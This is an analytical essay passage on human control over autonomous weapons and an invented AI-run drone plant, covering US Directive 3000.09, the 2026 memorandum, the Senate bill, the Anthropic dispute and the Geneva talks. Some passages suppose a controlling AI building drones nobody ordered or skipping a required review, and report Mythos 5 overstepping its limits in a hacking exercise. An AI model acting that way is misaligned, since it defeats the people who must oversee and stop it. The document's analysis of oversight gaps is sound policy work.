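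Neither experiment tested the mistake that matters most to someone on the loop, which is failing to notice a fault when no alarm sounds. The cadets' survey took a median of 12 minutes, so it provides little evidence of how people would perform in the last hour of a night shift. Earlier research cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people over-trust a machine more when it is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. A factory AI that made one error per 1,000 decisions might therefore be harder to supervise than one that made 50.

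### When the machine should act first

People also overrule machines that are right. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the reading.

Five years earlier, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov had also distrusted a computer. When it reported five incoming American missiles, he told his superiors it was a false alarm. He was right. The satellite had detected sunlight on clouds, not rocket engines. Sharkey says an autonomous system would have decided to fire, but that depends on its programming. A designer could have made it wait for a second sensor to confirm the launch.

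Automatic defence is most clearly useful when many missiles arrive together. If 20 come within a minute and a crew needs 10 seconds to approve each shot, it can approve only six in that time. Hawley, despite his criticism, accepts that such attacks require a high level of automation, and warns that operators who trust the machine too little can also cause a disaster. After the second shootdown in 2003, the US Air Force barred Patriots from firing without its specific approval. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, so the rule effectively took the Patriots out of the war, although Iraq happened to fire no more ballistic missiles.

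The surroundings matter as much as the speed. According to Hawley, the Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system of the 1970s that was meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there are no friendly aircraft to hit. The same logic was dangerous lower down, in crowded skies. (Safeguard never fought, so nobody knows how well it would have worked.)

### Approvals at the invented plant

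Except for machine control, decisions in a drone factory take hours or days, so people have far more time to check them than an air-defence crew has to check its own.

| Decision | Time available | Arrangement | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor speeds, oven temperatures | Milliseconds to minutes | Out of the loop, within fixed limits | The controller carries on |
| Tonight's schedule | Hours | On the loop | The schedule runs |
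| Standard parts, up to a spending limit | Hours to days | On the loop | The order goes out |
| Large or unusual purchases | Days | In the loop | Nobody gets paid |
| New designs and drone software | Days | In the loop | The old version stays in use |
| Loading explosives | Hours | In the loop | The drones stay empty |
| Releasing a consignment | Hours | In the loop | The lorry stays in the yard |
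| Production goals | Weeks | In the loop | The old target stands |

Emergency stops are an exception. A machine should be able to halt the line without human approval, but restarting work in the explosives store should require it.

These approvals need few people. Suppose that on a typical day the plant has one consignment that takes an hour to check, one explosives order that takes half an hour, ten large purchases at 15 minutes each and two hours of work on a software change. That is six hours, less than one person's shift. If the owner instead required approval for each of 20 assembly steps on about 330 drones a day, the staff would have to approve about 6,600 steps. At six seconds each, this would take 11 hours, and the approvals would probably become a rubber stamp like the one the officers described in Gaza.

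A person who signs for consignments still needs the other five conditions. If the controlling AI supplies all the paperwork, the signer can confirm only that the AI's records agree with one another. Staff could also become complacent after a year without a bad consignment. Hawley recommends training Patriot crews on difficult cases, and the plant could similarly rehearse with false orders.

The arrangement is also easy to reverse. In a war, an owner frustrated by delays could let consignments leave unless someone objects within an hour. The same person would still do the checking, but if they missed one message, a day's production of drones could leave the factory.

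### Factory approval and the missing pilot

If the finished drones choose their own targets, human approvals at the factory might seem to make up for the lack of a pilot. The Netherlands has made a related argument about meaningful human control, the standard that many states want for such weapons. The Dutch view is that people can exercise this control in "the wider loop", according to The Strategist's *Regulating autonomous weapons*. This includes decisions people make before launch, such as which weapon to use and where.

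Approval at the factory provides some of this control. An official who approves the software can limit how far the drone flies, how long it searches and which objects it treats as targets. Refusing a consignment of drones prevents every attack they would have made. But an official who approves the software in March cannot know that in June an ambulance will be parked beside a target tank, or that the tank's crew will be trying to surrender. Approval at the factory can reduce the harm unsupervised drones do, but it cannot replace a judgment about a particular attack.

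Drone pilots cannot make up for missing approvals at the factory. Even if they carefully check every strike, they may be working for a customer who should never have received the drones.

The number of drones also affects how well operators can review attacks. Reviewing 10,000 attacks at one minute each takes about 167 hours, roughly a month's work for one person, if the attacks are spread out. If the customer launches 1,000 drones at once and each allows 10 seconds for a veto, the customer needs 1,000 operators, because someone who takes six seconds per review can check only one drone in that time. Before signing a release, the official could ask how many drones the customer plans to launch at once and how many operators it has, and hold back any drones those operators couldn't supervise.

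## Appropriate human judgment: the rules in the United States

US policy does not require a person to approve each attack by an autonomous weapon, although people often assume that it does. The main rule is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Defense Department (now called the Department of War by the Trump administration) first issued in 2012 and replaced in 2023. The 2023 version requires designers to let people apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when a weapon uses force, but it does not use the phrase "human in the loop."

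An autonomous weapon, by definition, needs no further human action once activated, and the directive sets out how one can be approved. The directive therefore does not require a person to approve every attack. If it did, no weapon that fits the definition could pass the review.

### What counts as judgment

A commander can exercise judgment before the launch. Suppose a commander sends 50 of the invented plant's drones to look for tanks along three kilometres of road for 20 minutes, knowing that civilians have left the area. Nobody approves the individual attacks, but the commander has chosen the place, the time and the kind of target. The directive requires the drones to keep to limits like these, and a drone that cannot must break off the attack or get more input from its operator.

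The directive also requires that trained operators be able to understand the weapon's controls, see its status and know how to switch its functions on and off. These rules would have helped the Patriot officer in 2003 who did not realise that "ready" now meant "fire".

But the directive never defines "appropriate". It sets no minimum time for reviewing a target and no maximum number of drones per operator, so it does not clearly forbid giving one person ten seconds to veto 40 attacks. The standard is flexible because a ship's gun firing at missiles over open sea needs less supervision than a drone searching a town. However, this flexibility also lets an official call almost any arrangement appropriate, and outsiders have no number to check it against.

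The standard has barely changed since 2012. A 2017 revision only updated titles and references (Department of Defense, *DoDD 3000.09*, 2012). Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original, called the 2023 version the first major update. But Garamone (2023), in the department's own account, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, described the core as unchanged. Human Rights Watch (2023) agreed that the changes were not radical and called the directive an inadequate response to the risks.

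### Two reviews and several exemptions

The directive works mainly through a senior review, which an autonomous weapon must pass twice. The first review comes before formal development, roughly when engineers have finished a preliminary design, and the second comes before fielding. Three officials must approve the weapon each time. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest military officer, take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition in the second.

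In the first review, the officials check that the design allows appropriate human judgment and that its method of choosing targets accounts for the risk to people and objects that aren't targets. They also need a preliminary legal review and a plan for testing. By the second review, the developer must have tested the weapon under realistic conditions, including against an enemy trying to defeat it, and shown that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

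Four kinds of weapon do not need the senior review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected.
- Supervised defences for bases and crewed vehicles, when they fire at objects, not people, to stop sudden or massed attacks. The Phalanx gun on warships is a likely example.
- Supervised weapons that protect remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles in the same way.
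- Weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, for instance by jamming their electronics.

These weapons must still meet the standard of human judgment and be tested. For the second and third kinds, the exemption depends on an operator who can step in before the weapon does unacceptable damage. The Patriot shootdowns showed that an operator may be able to step in and still not do so in time.

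In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review. The separate requirements for testing and a legal check would still apply. In a war, however, the department might want waivers for the very weapons it has had the least time to test.

Whether the directive requires senior review of the hypothetical plant's drones depends on their software. A drone that only homes in on a vehicle its operator has marked needs no such review, but one with a second mode that lets it search for a new target does, even if most units never use that mode. Before changing an approved weapon so that it works autonomously, commanders must get approval for that use.

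Software updates make this hard to administer. A drone that has passed review must be reviewed twice more if its algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected countermeasures change "substantially". If an update of that size came every three weeks, as it might in a war like Ukraine's, the plant would need about 17 approvals a year for development and 17 for fielding, and three of the department's most senior officials would have to give each one. The officials would probably ask for waivers or decide that most updates were not substantial.

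The number of drones, by contrast, makes no difference, because the officials approve a type of weapon rather than each unit. One pair of approvals could cover 120 or 120,000 drones a year.

Little is publicly known about how the reviews work in practice. Human Rights Watch cites a 2019 report by the Congressional Research Service, which knew of no weapon that had gone through a review. In January 2023 a department official told campaigners that he could not comment on individual weapons. Developers may have worked only on weapons in the exempt categories, or the reviews may be secret.

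Nor can a small survey tell how well the rest of the department manages its AI. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed ten AI projects in October 2026. Suppose that ten projects chosen at random all turned out to follow every rule. With 95 per cent confidence, one could conclude only that the share of rule-breakers among all projects was below

1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 26 per cent.

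### The 2026 memorandum

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered a new version of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the secretary of war 90 days, until 3 September, to issue it and required him to review the directive every year. There is no clear public evidence that he met the deadline, so the 2023 text is the latest version known to be public, although a newer one may exist.

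The memorandum gives only a rough idea of what an update would change. It does not repeat or repeal the standard of appropriate human judgment. The new version must ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command", which the memorandum defines as a succession of individuals. Read literally, this excludes AI from the chain. The memorandum also requires every AI system that the national security agencies adopt to be controllable, meaning that someone can monitor and correct what it does. A person on the loop would satisfy that definition.

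The privacy group EPIC argued in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum's support for civil liberties is only nominal. Vinh Nguyen, the first chief responsible AI officer of the National Security Agency (NSA), wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations that the memorandum was not deregulation and that its purpose was to manage the government's dependence on AI companies. The text partly supports both views, since it directs agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers" to rapid deployment and also to test what they deploy.

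Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, proposes keeping the directive's definitions and updating them. That seems sensible for the line between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, which is fairly clear on paper, but "appropriate" needs a definition more than any other word.

Military doctrine may be changing faster than the directive. Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that US targeting doctrine foresees AI initiating actions while people monitor it, which would put those people on the loop. How much this changes depends on the action. The directive already allows AI in a semi-autonomous weapon to move a camera or propose a target. If the AI can choose a target and start the attack, the weapon is autonomous and normally needs the senior review. Doctrine cannot remove that requirement, because the directive requires the chairman of the Joint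 Chiefs to write doctrine for these weapons in accordance with it.

### A command for autonomous warfare

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new organisation for such weapons, the Autonomous Warfare Command, on 30 September 2026. It would be the military's twelfth combatant command, according to *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026). Combatant commands direct operations, usually with equipment that the Army, Navy and other services buy, but the new one would also have "service-like authorities". MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* reported that Hegseth wants to combine procurement with operations and move "decisions and dollars" closer to frontline units.

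He had already put the department's drone programmes under a single manager in July (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). That manager's office now leads Project Agincourt, which is setting up the command. A memo of 30 November gave the office until 7 January to propose a commander to the president and until 1 October 2027 to have the command working at a basic level (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command's approved mission includes working with industry to build unmanned weapons rapidly and in large numbers, so it could easily become the invented plant's main customer.

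A new combatant command needs legislation, but Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported in early December that support in Congress was weak. According to the memo, the secretary can delegate powers he already holds if Congress does not act.

The directive would bind the new commander, since it covers the whole department. But it gives the duties of designing, testing and legally reviewing weapons to the military services, the defence agencies and Special Operations Command, which already buys some of its own equipment. Unless an updated directive adds the Autonomous Warfare Command to that list, the command could buy drones without clearly having those duties.

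Combining buyer and user could let soldiers who have seen a drone fail get it fixed in days. But a commander who needs drones tonight is poorly placed to decide that they require another month of tests. This makes the senior review more important, because its three officials do not work for the commander.

### The Senate's proposed law

The 2023 directive is department policy, so a later secretary can rewrite it. The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed putting much of it into law through the National Defense Authorization Act for 2027, the annual defence policy bill. The table compares the directive with the proposal's main provisions, as described in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

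| Subject | The Senate committee's text | The 2023 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision | Human operators must be able to supervise the system | Required for the exempt defensive weapons |
| Intervention | A way to intervene or end the attack | Clear procedures for switching functions on and off |
| Fail-safes | A mechanism that allows manual control | The weapon breaks off or contacts its operator if it cannot keep to its limits |
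| Monitoring | Adequate data for the people in control | Clear feedback on the weapon's status |
| Records | The data and logic behind target selection | Technology and data that staff can audit |
| Testing | Realistic tests, with criteria set in law | Realistic tests, as department policy |
| Incidents | A repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses | No repository |
| Nuclear weapons | No AI or autonomy in any decision to launch or detonate | No specific rule |

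The first three provisions go furthest beyond the directive. They would probably rule out a weapon that nobody could stop, but it is uncertain how strictly they would apply to a small drone. If an enemy jams the drone's radio, no operator can supervise it or take manual control. If the law required only a design that *allows* supervision, the drone would comply while its link worked. A stricter reading would require it to turn back or crash harmlessly when the link failed, which would make jamming a very effective defence.

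The repository could be the most useful addition. There are few serious accidents to learn from, but near misses are more common. If the Army had recorded every false missile track that a Patriot produced in training, it might have seen the danger before the shootdowns. The records of target selection would also help, because an investigator could find out why a drone chose a particular truck.

The nuclear ban covers only the decision to launch. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed a separate ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets, but the committee left it out. An AI could still recommend what to strike, as the language models did in the simulated crises.

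The headline of Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) overstates the bill, which would ban lethal force by AI only "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". The directive uses the same standard and does not define it. The committee also urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. The bill does add that commanders must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility". O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, credit this provision to Senator Mark Kelly, whose own bill, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), has the same phrase in its title. The provision makes clear who answers for an attack but does not guarantee that this person could have prevented it.

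The department's office for operational testing would handle most of the enforcement. The Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds, so it could have to check more weapons under the law with far fewer people.

In early December, it was still uncertain whether the text would survive. The committee had approved its bill by 18 votes to 9 in June (Breaking Defense, 2026). According to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), the House passed its version by 216 to 212 in July, while a motion to begin debate in the full Senate won 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 needed. Staff from the two armed services committees then began working out a compromise. Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA* reported that the talks were in their final stretch around 2 December and that party leaders were considering merging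 the bill with a government funding bill.

If no final bill passes before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, both versions lapse. The rules on autonomous weapons would have a good chance of returning, because they largely follow a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, who is in line to chair the Senate committee, and because the committee's Republican majority also accepted them. A president who wants faster adoption of AI could still veto a later bill, though presidents are usually reluctant to veto the whole defence act over one part.

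### The Anthropic dispute

While Congress debated limits, Anthropic, an AI supplier, refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. It argued that current models were not reliable enough to kill without human supervision. The Defense Department wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose. It held that officials and commanders answer for how the military fights, and that a software company should not be able to veto lawful operations.

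Talks broke down in February 2026. The government cancelled all federal contracts with Anthropic and called it a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic responded with two lawsuits, according to Puresource News, a news aggregator. In March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation made under another law. Neither ruling settled whether the government had acted lawfully.

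Both sides have a reasonable case. An army cannot plan an operation around a tool whose maker may forbid its use halfway through, and voters can remove a president but have no say over a company's terms of use. Anthropic knows more about its models' faults than most customers do, and Mythos 5 later overstepped its limits in the UK AI Security Institute's hacking exercise, which supported the company's caution.

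The June memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, or change it significantly without the government's knowledge and approval. The wording leaves some doubt about whether a company could shut down a system remotely with approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this policy, as far as the law allows. They may grant exceptions of up to a year.

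A supplier can therefore refuse to sell, but it has little control over what happens after a sale. Even a refusal works only if competitors refuse too, or if their models are much worse. The second condition may sometimes hold. Puresource News also reported that the NSA had a waiver to use Anthropic's Claude Mythos despite the cancelled contracts, which suggests that the government had no equally good substitute for some tasks.

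The dispute may have influenced Congress more than the Pentagon. Bloomberg Law linked it to the Senate bill, which covers both of Anthropic's concerns and would also ban the use of AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. The bill's weapons rule is weaker than Anthropic's limit because it would permit full autonomy with enough human judgment. Neither the company's limit nor the bill's rule clearly covers a factory. An AI that ran the invented plant would not break the limit on autonomous weapons if the plant built only drones that people fly.

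### Which rules reach the factory

Most of these rules apply to the plant's products and not to the AI that makes them.

| Rule | The drones | The controlling AI |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Covered if the department develops, buys or uses them | Not covered, because it is not a weapon system |
| The Senate text, if enacted | Covered | Probably not covered, because making a drone is not a use of force |
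| The June memorandum | Any AI in them must be controllable | Covered if a national security agency adopts it; unclear if a contractor runs it |
| The department's rules on AI-written software | A person approves AI-made changes to safety-critical code | Covered when it writes such code for the department |

The directive comes closest to covering the controlling AI when the AI sends software to the drones through the update server. If an update let the drones choose a wider range of targets, the new version would probably need a senior review. If the AI skipped that review, the department would be in breach of its own policy. But commanders are responsible for preventing unapproved changes in the field, and they might not know that an update had changed anything important.

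Software rules that took effect in September fill part of this gap. They treat AI-generated code as unverified and require a person to approve any AI-made change to safety- or security-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The rules would apply to the drones' targeting software, and perhaps to the plant's machine controls if the department owned them. They do not cover decisions that involve no code, such as how many drones to build.

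How clearly the June memorandum applies depends on who owns the plant. If the Army ran it as a depot, the memorandum would require somebody to be able to monitor and correct the controlling AI. That would formally rule out unchecked control, although the memorandum creates no rights that an outsider could enforce in court. It is less clear whether the memorandum would cover a private contractor's AI, because the Army would have adopted the drones but not necessarily the system that scheduled their production.

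The memorandum's rule against interference by suppliers could remove one outside check. If the plant runs on a commercial model and the AI starts to build drones nobody ordered, a developer with remote access might be the first to notice and could shut the model down. But if the military depends on the plant, the memorandum requires agencies to make sure the developer can't do this. The rule is sensible because a hacker or a hostile owner could use the same access to stop production during a war. The plant's owner or the government therefore needs a separate way to stop the AI.

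The strongest limit on the number of drones is a budget law unrelated to AI. Until 11 December 2026, the department was running on a stopgap funding act that, according to Greenberg Traurig, barred it from raising production rates above the previous year's level. An AI at a plant that worked only for the department could not lawfully double its output at public expense, even to meet a target. But such acts are temporary, and a private plant could still use its own money or sell to other customers. For foreign sales, the directive only refers to the department's existing approval process.

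The 2026 defence act requires an AI Futures Steering Committee of senior Pentagon officials to write policy on governing advanced AI, according to LawAI. The committee could deal with the gap by extending senior review to any AI that places orders for weapons, changes their software or releases them. Until the committee or Congress does so, a contractor could probably let an AI decide when a consignment leaves the plant without breaking any of the rules in the table. The Army could prevent this in its own contracts by accepting only consignments that a named person has approved.

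## Meaningful human control: the international rules

International law, like the American rules, mostly governs weapons and how people use them, not the factories that make them. It already applies to autonomous weapons. Governments disagree about whether these weapons also need a separate treaty, and have been discussing the question in Geneva since 2014.

### What the law already requires

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, binds states and people whatever technology they use. Three of its rules matter most for an attack drone:

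- *Distinction*: attackers may aim only at fighters and military objects, not at civilians or civilian objects.
- *Proportionality*: they must not attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive compared with the military advantage.
- *Precautions*: they must take feasible steps to spare civilians, including checking that the target is a lawful one.

The same drone can satisfy the first rule in one place and fail it in another. Suppose its software recognises 95 per cent of tanks and mistakes 1 per cent of civilian vehicles for tanks. In an area with 20 tanks and 20 civilian vehicles, it would pick out on average 19 tanks and 0.2 civilian vehicles, so about one target in 100 would be civilian. On a road with 20 tanks and 1,000 civilian vehicles, it would pick out 19 tanks and 10 civilian vehicles, so about one target in three would be civilian.

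Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, is meant to catch such problems early. A state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. A reviewer could approve the drone above for open country and forbid its use near busy roads. But each state reviews its own weapons and does not have to publish the result. At the United Nations talks in Geneva, Ukraine's delegate pointed out that some states outside the protocol have effective reviews and some members have none (automatic transcript, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). The United States, which is outside the protocol, reviews its weapons under its own policy.

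The duty to check the target is the hardest to reconcile with autonomy. Sari (2026) divides it into four tasks: gathering information, judging how reliable it is, deciding what the law says about the target, and picking out the particular person or object. Sari argues that the duty concerns the thing the weapon actually strikes, so a commander cannot complete it when activating a weapon that has not yet found a target. People still do part of the work in advance. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* notes that they choose the profile the weapon looks for and how close a match must be. A treaty could settle whether a machine may do the rest.

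### The Red Cross proposal

*Meaningful human control* has no agreed legal definition, but it is a stricter standard than the US one, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". Its supporters usually mean that people understand what a weapon will do, limit where and when it does it, and can intervene. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the working draft of the expert group in Geneva, uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It is more specific than the US standard, calling for a way to deactivate the weapon in time and for limits on the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, though each state would set its own numerical limits.

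The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes humanitarian law, proposes a treaty in two parts. The first would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects people cannot adequately predict. The second would restrict all other autonomous weapons, partly by limiting their targets to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars.

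The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) explains the second restriction using the example of a civilian bus. The bus is a military objective while it carries troops, but it may be back in civilian service by the time an autonomous weapon strikes it. A tank's status is much less likely to change. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon that targets soldiers would not risk attacking some who were wounded or surrendering. It also fears that police forces, armed groups and criminals would acquire such weapons.

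Under this proposal, the invented plant could still make drones that search for tanks, but not drones that search for infantry. The anti-tank drones could not attack an ordinary van, even if soldiers had borrowed it. An army would probably consider this a serious limitation, since many of a small drone's targets are ordinary vehicles and people on foot. The proposal also protects soldiers only from weapons that search for people, so a surrendering crew inside a tank would still be in danger.

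### The September text

The talks take place under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose protocols cover arms such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members set up an expert group on autonomous weapons in 2016, after three years of preliminary meetings, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. From 2024 to 2026 the group met formally for 30 days to work on a set of "elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, described the result in the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

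The group officially adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, but Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the adoption took place the next morning. The chair had "stopped the clock", a practice diplomats use to finish after a deadline.

One of the report's achievements is a working definition based on what a weapon can do. According to the United Nations transcript, In den Bosch, the chair, said that the designer's purpose and the weapon's main function were irrelevant. The definition therefore covers a drone that can search for its own targets, even if its maker sells it as a piloted drone with an emergency mode. In den Bosch also distinguished between a particular formation that people have identified and a whole class of targets, much as the Pentagon's directive does.

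Other parts of the text became weaker. Human Rights Watch says that Russia, the United States and others secured the removal of references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The text also used to refer to all international law and now refers only to humanitarian law. Glavcom's *ШІ отримує більше свободи*, a Ukrainian news report, relays a Washington Post account based on three people familiar with the closed final session. They said the American and Russian delegations, with roughly ten lawyers each, proposed amendments for about 15 hours, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes. Austria later complained publicly that "a few delegations", which it did not name, had made last-minute and partly fundamental changes.

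According to the same account, the two countries removed a requirement that a person check AI-identified targets before a strike. This may overstate what the text had required. The December draft called for a human to assess the legal obligations, with particular regard to the effects of the weapon's targeting functions, and a commander could arguably do that before launch. A check before every strike would have put a human in the loop, so the weapon would no longer have been autonomous.

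Some objections to the deleted words were legal ones rather than attempts to escape control. Britain said that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" had no distinct legal meaning, although it was willing to keep explainability. Even without these words, humanitarian law still forbids attacks whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires. But a duty to build predictable and reliable weapons would have given engineers something to test before delivery, while the general rule relies more on people judging each attack.

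### Consensus and the November conference

In October 2026, 163 states voted in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, to call for negotiating an instrument on autonomous weapons, according to an ICRC statement quoted by Anews. The committee had approved a resolution in 2025 by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). The full Assembly then adopted that resolution by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions (UN General Assembly official record, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2025). Support was already very broad in 2025, and the main change in 2026 was a more direct call for negotiations. Such resolutions express a political view and cannot oblige any state to join a treaty.

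The Geneva convention works by consensus, so a decision passes only if no member formally objects. A single state can therefore block a treaty. In 2021 a majority wanted negotiations, but according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021), Russia, the United States, India and Israel were mainly responsible for preventing them. The conference agreed to ten more days of talks instead.

Consensus also gives a reluctant state influence over the wording, because a government that would accept having no text can demand changes from governments that want one. On the day before the September deadline, Norway called the chair's draft a "razor-thin landing zone" and warned that it might not accept a weaker one, but it still joined the consensus.

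At the review conference that ended on 21 November, some delegations refused to accept the word "negotiate", so the others agreed to "develop" an instrument instead, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Experts now have two years to draft it and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, said the path to a binding instrument was "still open". The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". The mandate is a clear advance on 2021 because governments have now agreed to produce an instrument of some kind, but any state that opposes binding rules can object again after the two years.

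Supporters could instead write a treaty outside the convention, as states did for anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Opponents could not block it, but it would bind only the states that joined, which probably would not include the largest makers of autonomous weapons. Members can also leave. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states withdrew from the mine treaty because they feared a Russian attack.

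### What governments want

The United States argues that existing law is enough because humanitarian law applies to what an attack does and needs no separate rules for each new technology. It also argues that an accurate autonomous weapon might kill fewer civilians than artillery or a frightened soldier, in which case a ban could lead to more civilian deaths. But governments have published little evidence on how accurate these weapons are in combat, and outsiders cannot check the claim because national reviews are secret. The current administration also objects to international control of AI in general. In September, President Trump told the General Assembly that his country rejected what he called a globalist scheme to control the technology, according to Glavcom.

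Russia takes a similar view. It told the United Nations meeting that it saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions and that autonomous weapons had big advantages. It accepts that human control is important but wants each state to decide what form that control takes. It also called talks in any other forum counterproductive, perhaps because it would have no veto in a treaty process outside the convention.

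China has said it supports a ban, but only on use. Since 2018 it has defined the weapons as those that are lethal, act without human control throughout the task, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. A weapon must have all five features, so a designer could avoid the definition by adding a stop command that works. Every tank-hunting drone the invented plant builds could fall outside it. In September China said it had made concessions on key points but still had concerns, and it later welcomed the report. It is unclear whether China will now give up its narrower definition.

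Ukraine has the strongest practical reason to want autonomy, because Russian jamming cuts the link between pilots and drones. A drone flying at 25 metres a second that loses its signal a kilometre from the target has to fly the last 40 seconds alone. If the pilot has already marked the target, the September definition would not treat the drone as autonomous, so a treaty based on it need not affect this use. The treaty would affect drones that look for new targets after losing the link, which may be the only useful ones in a heavily jammed area.

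Ukraine, which needs autonomous weapons, nevertheless supported most of the draft in September. It defended the duty to review modified weapons and asked for tests that reproduce the conditions of real use. It also wanted "must" instead of "should" in the text on reducing bias.

Supporters of a treaty worry that without one, each government will interpret the law to suit its own weapons, as Austria argued. They also want clear limits before the weapons spread. The UN human rights office has warned that armed groups and criminals could obtain machines that target people, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). By September, 76 states had said they were ready to negotiate, 70 of them members of the convention. Richard Lennane, an ICRC disarmament adviser, told the Washington Post that treaties on chemical and biological weapons and on mines had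 changed how states fight. That is true, but many armies found chemical weapons awkward to use and of little value. Cheap drones that are unaffected by jamming are much more attractive, so a ban on them would probably face more pressure from the start.

### Voluntary promises

Governments have also made legally non-binding promises. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it, though not Russia or China. The endorsing states promise legal reviews, training, testing, and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration's concept of military AI is unusually broad and includes payroll and accounting software, so unlike the weapons treaties, it could cover an AI that ran a state-owned arsenal.

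The REAIM summits, a series of conferences on responsible military AI, have produced similar principles. The first took place in The Hague in 2023 and the second in Seoul in 2024. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of 85 countries signed the final document, and the United States and China were not among them.

The clearest international statement on human control concerns nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use them. A year later the General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems by 118 votes to 9, according to the United Nations. France and Russia voted against. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reported that the United States had also opposed it in committee. France and the United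 States both say that humans will control their nuclear weapons, but that did not lead them to support the resolution.

### Production, numbers and the plant's AI

The December 2025 draft did contain a rule about production, under which states were to refrain from manufacturing, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that "cannot be used in compliance with IHL" (international humanitarian law). They could keep, acquire or transfer such weapons only for training and for developing countermeasures, in "the minimum quantity necessary".

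This would hardly have limited the hypothetical plant, because the limit on quantity applied only to weapons that no army could lawfully use. A drone that hunts tanks can be used lawfully in an empty desert, so the plant could have made any number of them.

The chair removed even this modest rule from the revised draft, which UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, dates to 3 September. Chile, Cuba, New Zealand and the Philippines regretted its removal, according to the UN transcript. Accounts of the final night do not suggest that it came back. The clause had drafting problems. Ukraine had asked whether it was an absolute ban like those on weapons of mass destruction, and Australia had wanted any future treaty to spell out the exceptions for countermeasures.

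| Text | Legal force | Production and numbers | The AI that runs the plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanitarian law and Article 36 | Binding | No limit on lawful weapons | Not covered, though a weapon it alters may need review |
| ICRC proposal | None yet | Would ban developing drones that target people | Not covered |
| December 2025 draft | None | No manufacture of weapons that cannot be used lawfully | Perhaps, through control "across the lifecycle" |
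| Political Declaration | Voluntary | No limit | Perhaps, in a state-owned plant |

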